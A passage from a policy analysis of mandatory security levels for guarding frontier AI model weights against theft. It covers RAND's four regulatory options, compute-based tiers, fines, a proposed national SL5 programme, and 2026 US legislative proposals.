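Mandatory security levels could be expensive for small AI developers. RAND's benchmarks for SL3 include a security team of at least two dozen people, which is more than the entire staff of a 20-person company. In the defence industry, many firms with fewer than 50 employees say that security rules are a serious barrier to government work, and some have given up that work.

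A threshold can exempt these firms. Belfield argues that only a few companies can afford frontier training, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on it. This answers Sacks's objection as long as the threshold keeps pace with the industry. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models pose their own dangers, particularly if anyone can download and alter them. Those dangers may justify other rules, but not a duty to keep the weights secret after the developer has published them.

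#### State power over private laboratories

A regulator that can halt a company's work has power over a technology that governments also want for themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses how to keep AI under control but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. One Senate bill lends this concern some support. According to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), it would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before release, and the department could nationalise a model it considered too dangerous.

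Amodei shares part of this concern. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a CBS interview in which he said that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company and that he would prefer oversight by several democracies.

Enforcing a duty to protect model weights requires fewer government powers than licensing AI development. Officials must be able to inspect security, order repairs and impose fines, but they don't need a copy of the model or a say in what it may be used for. A legislature could let companies appeal to a court and require inspectors to leave sensitive findings on the premises. The state's power is harder to limit at SL5, because a company would probably need help from intelligence agencies, which would then know a great deal about how to break into its systems.

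### RAND's four options

In 2025 Mitch and colleagues described four ways the US government and industry could strengthen AI security, offering them as illustrations that policymakers could adapt.

#### A law with a regulator

Congress would pass a law requiring developers of high-risk models to prevent theft, misuse and tampering. A strengthened version of CAISI, inside the Commerce Department, would write the rules and inspect companies. A board of five members, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm, would oversee the main decisions. Duties would depend on the number of computational operations that went into training:

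| Tier | Training computation | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | more than 10²⁶ operations | a security plan against states; regular audits; government penetration tests; continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | a plan for the baseline measures; a yearly audit |
| 3, low risk | less than 10²³ | registration; the baseline measures; self-certification |

The baseline could roughly follow SL3. The rules for stronger protection would specify outcomes generally consistent with SL3 and SL4. A sample rule from Mitch and colleagues would require a company to "prevent" sophisticated states from stealing or altering its weights. This is stricter than any of RAND's levels, since SL4 only requires stopping most standard state operations. Arden could meet SL4 and still break the rule the first time a state succeeded. A better rule would copy SL4's qualified wording.

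Companies would report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and send the regulator a summary of lesser ones every quarter. A company that failed an audit might have 30 days to correct a critical fault and 90 days for a moderate one. If it didn't, it could face a fine:

| Violation | Example | Illustrative fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | a late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 each |
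| Significant | repeated failure to install core measures | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | wilful negligence | from $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day |

Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a company's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, such as 2 percent. If Arden's revenue were $2 billion, the cap would be $40 million, and a critical violation would reach it after six days. But in the earlier example, SL4 would cost Arden $100 million a year, so Arden could save money by paying the maximum fine every year. Enforcement would then have to depend mainly on the regulator's power to suspend training, which makes the worry about state power harder to dismiss.

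#### Authorisation for federal use

The White House could require developers to secure their models before federal agencies use them. This needs only a policy memorandum and a change to purchasing rules, so it could happen faster than a law. An accredited assessor would test the developer, and an extension of the FedRAMP office would grant an authorisation for a fixed period, such as two years. The level would depend on the government data that the model handles:

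| Authorisation | Typical data | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | personal or financial information, such as staff records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | law enforcement, transport and infrastructure security data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret information | SL5 |

Unlike FedRAMP today, this scheme would examine how the developer protects the model itself. But the data an agency enters is a poor guide to how dangerous the model would be if stolen. Arden-3 might need only a low authorisation to answer questions for a personnel office, even if it could find software flaws that a foreign intelligence service would pay millions for. The low category is also broad, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against criminal syndicates.

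The high category requires SL5, which no developer can meet yet, so no model could be authorised to work on Secret information. The government would have to grant exceptions or stop using AI for that work. Until SL5 is possible, it would make more sense to require SL4 and set a schedule for raising the requirement.

#### Industry certification

Developers could set up a consortium that writes standards, accredits auditors and certifies companies. Government representatives could attend its committees but not vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept audits. The consortium could publish a member's failure or withdraw its certificate. Participants would know which measures work in an AI laboratory and might take their own rules more seriously. But they might also write lenient rules, and a company with poor security could stay out.

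The American electricity industry tried a similar approach. After a blackout in 1965 left more than 30 million people without power, the industry created a body to promote reliability through voluntary standards, but some companies didn't fully follow them. The body asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. This is a reason not to rely on certification alone, although the consortium's standards could still be useful if a regulator adopted them later.

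#### Voluntary cooperation

Governments could help willing companies improve their security without creating compliance rules. They could write standards, share intelligence, lend penetration testers and help vet staff. This is the least demanding option for companies, but it improves security the least because companies that don't want help won't change. It can also prepare governments for the other options, since a regulator would need the same standards and testers.

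Mitch and colleagues compare the four options as follows:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with a regulator | high | high | high |
| Authorisation for federal use | medium | medium | medium |
| Industry certification | medium to low | medium to low | low |
| Voluntary cooperation | low | low | low |

### Whom the compute tiers would cover in 2026

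According to Belfield, no training run had used 10²⁶ operations as of September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵, and he thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be possible by 2030. Steady growth between those two points would put the largest runs at about 2 × 10²⁷ in mid-2026, or 20 times the Tier 1 threshold.

Companies seldom publish how much computation they use to train their models, so outsiders can't list exactly which developers Tier 1 would cover. The newest large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost certainly took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and those from Meta and xAI probably did too. Supporters of a mandate most want to cover these companies. But if the largest run used 2 × 10²⁷ operations, Tier 1 would also include a developer that used a twentieth as much. That developer would have to plan for attacks by states even if its model were no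 better than one that anyone could download.

Tier 2 is much too broad. It would include GPT-4, which free models have probably surpassed. Its lower limit of 10²³ operations is a two-hundredth of what GPT-4 used and about one twenty-thousandth of the estimate for 2026. A university group or a small company could cross that limit and would then need a security plan and a yearly audit.

Tier 3 has no lower limit. GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train, so a developer that trained a similar general-purpose model today would have to register it and certify the baseline measures. If the baseline followed SL3, the developer would need two dozen security staff to guard a model that few people would want to steal. Mitch and colleagues want requirements to be proportionate, but these sample tiers aren't, and on this point Sacks is right about the burden on small firms.

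The design lets the board set the thresholds, so the board could correct them. For example, it could define Tier 1 as a share of the largest known training run, such as a tenth, and exempt any model no more capable than the best free one. The board would also need to be able to add particular models by name, because a developer can train a capable model fairly cheaply on the answers of a stronger one. Capability tests could identify such models, but only after training.

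### What the evidence can support

RAND's ratings of the four options are judgements rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that little public data exists on how secure companies are under existing compliance rules, which left them "unable to draw firm conclusions" about which approach gives the best security. The burden of industry certification is also rated inconsistently, as low in the summary but moderate in the detailed comparison.

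None of the case studies shows that companies under a security mandate suffer fewer thefts than similar companies without one. To test this, researchers would need records of attacks on both groups, including thefts the companies did not detect.

A government that is unsure about requiring Security Level 4 (SL4) could start by requiring developers to state their security level and report thefts and attempted thefts in confidence. After a few years it would know more about whether higher levels help, though a handful of companies would provide little data, and an absence of reported thefts might only reflect poor detection.

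### A national sprint to SL5

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on the levels, has proposed an answer to the objection that a government can't demand what no company can build. The White House would coordinate a two- to three-year programme to develop the hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting needed for SL5. The aim would be to give the government the option of using SL5 quickly, without committing it to do so at once. Nevo argues that developing the tools wouldn't by itself slow AI research, and that a later government could require their use, reward it or leave the choice to companies.

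The programme would start with a study of whether existing sites could be converted. The Defense or Energy Department would then build small prototypes that could run models but not train them. If a company discovered after training that its model needed far better protection, it could also move the model to a prototype as an emergency measure. Arden, for example, could keep Arden-3 there while it rebuilt its own data centre.

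Full-scale secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and partnerships with private companies would run them, like the Energy Department's national laboratories. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and an insider's login. Nevo points out that commercial testers can't replicate such operations.

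Public money would remove much of the burden on companies, and prototypes would show which measures work before anyone made them compulsory. However, the most valuable models might end up in state-owned buildings, guarded by agencies that have their own uses for them. A company might reasonably want a contract that forbids the government from using or copying a model it is only housing. The tools might also go unused, and the option to move to SL5 would not protect a model until someone acted on it.

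Rosen and Covino's playbook for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, is more modest. It recommends faster work on standards for high-security data centres and a small pilot to find out what advanced protection costs. Neither step would bind developers. The pilot would be worthwhile whether or not a mandate follows, because it would replace some of the guesses about the cost of SL4 and SL5 with actual prices.

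### The 2026 legislative proposals

Anthropic has long argued for some regulation of AI, including mandatory risk assessments for models on sale. In June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests, which went beyond the voluntary reviews in President Trump's executive order.

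Under Anthropic's proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, publish a general description of their security, give a government agency the details on request and test their defences regularly. They would also report serious security incidents within 15 days and face civil penalties for false statements, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. The proposal's passage on security mentions well-resourced states but sets no security level, so a company could satisfy much of it at SL2.

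In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. The bill would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Commerce Department would license the reviewers and could restrict a company's work in the event of an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Officials would struggle to apply that term to poorly guarded model weights before they were stolen. The reviewers could find the weakness earlier, but only if they had been told what level of security to expect.

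On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower progress at the frontier. The testing would include simulated attacks on the safeguards for model weights and research secrets, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). After a defined administrative process, the government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei opposes a complete pause in AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

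Simulated attacks on model weights come closest to a mandatory security level in the outline. A legislator could make them one by specifying the attacker, for example an OC4 team for the most capable models, and what happens if the attack succeeds. Otherwise, a company could pass a weak test, or fail a strong one without consequence.

Sacks called the outline obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Hot Air makes a more personal accusation, that Anthropic's associates would fill the institutions that judge its competitors. The close ties between some evaluators and developers make this accusation somewhat more plausible. But whether the rules would favour Anthropic depends on their content. A requirement for SL4 above a high threshold would be expensive for Anthropic and would not apply to a start-up that adapts somebody else's model. Requiring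 all AI companies to hire evaluators from a short approved list would be much closer to what Sacks describes. A legislature can reduce this danger by having a public body write the levels and assign the assessors, and by publishing the reasons for each threshold.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic, but other developers support some kind of regulation. On the day Amodei published his outline, OpenAI's co-founders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Microsoft's head of AI has said there is no way forward without regulation. These statements concern the control of very capable systems, though, and agreement on that would not determine who must reach SL4 or by when.

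In September, Trump dismissed the calls for regulation and described the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax". In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto and therefore recommends light rules. The November elections gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

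RAND's option of federal authorisation avoids Congress but needs a memorandum from the same White House. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. California and New York already require large developers to publish how they protect their weights, and could add a minimum security level to those laws. The package that Obernolte and Trahan drafted would interfere with this, because for three years it would override state laws on how companies build AI models. If Congress passed that part without setting a security level of its own, developers would still have no minimum to meet.
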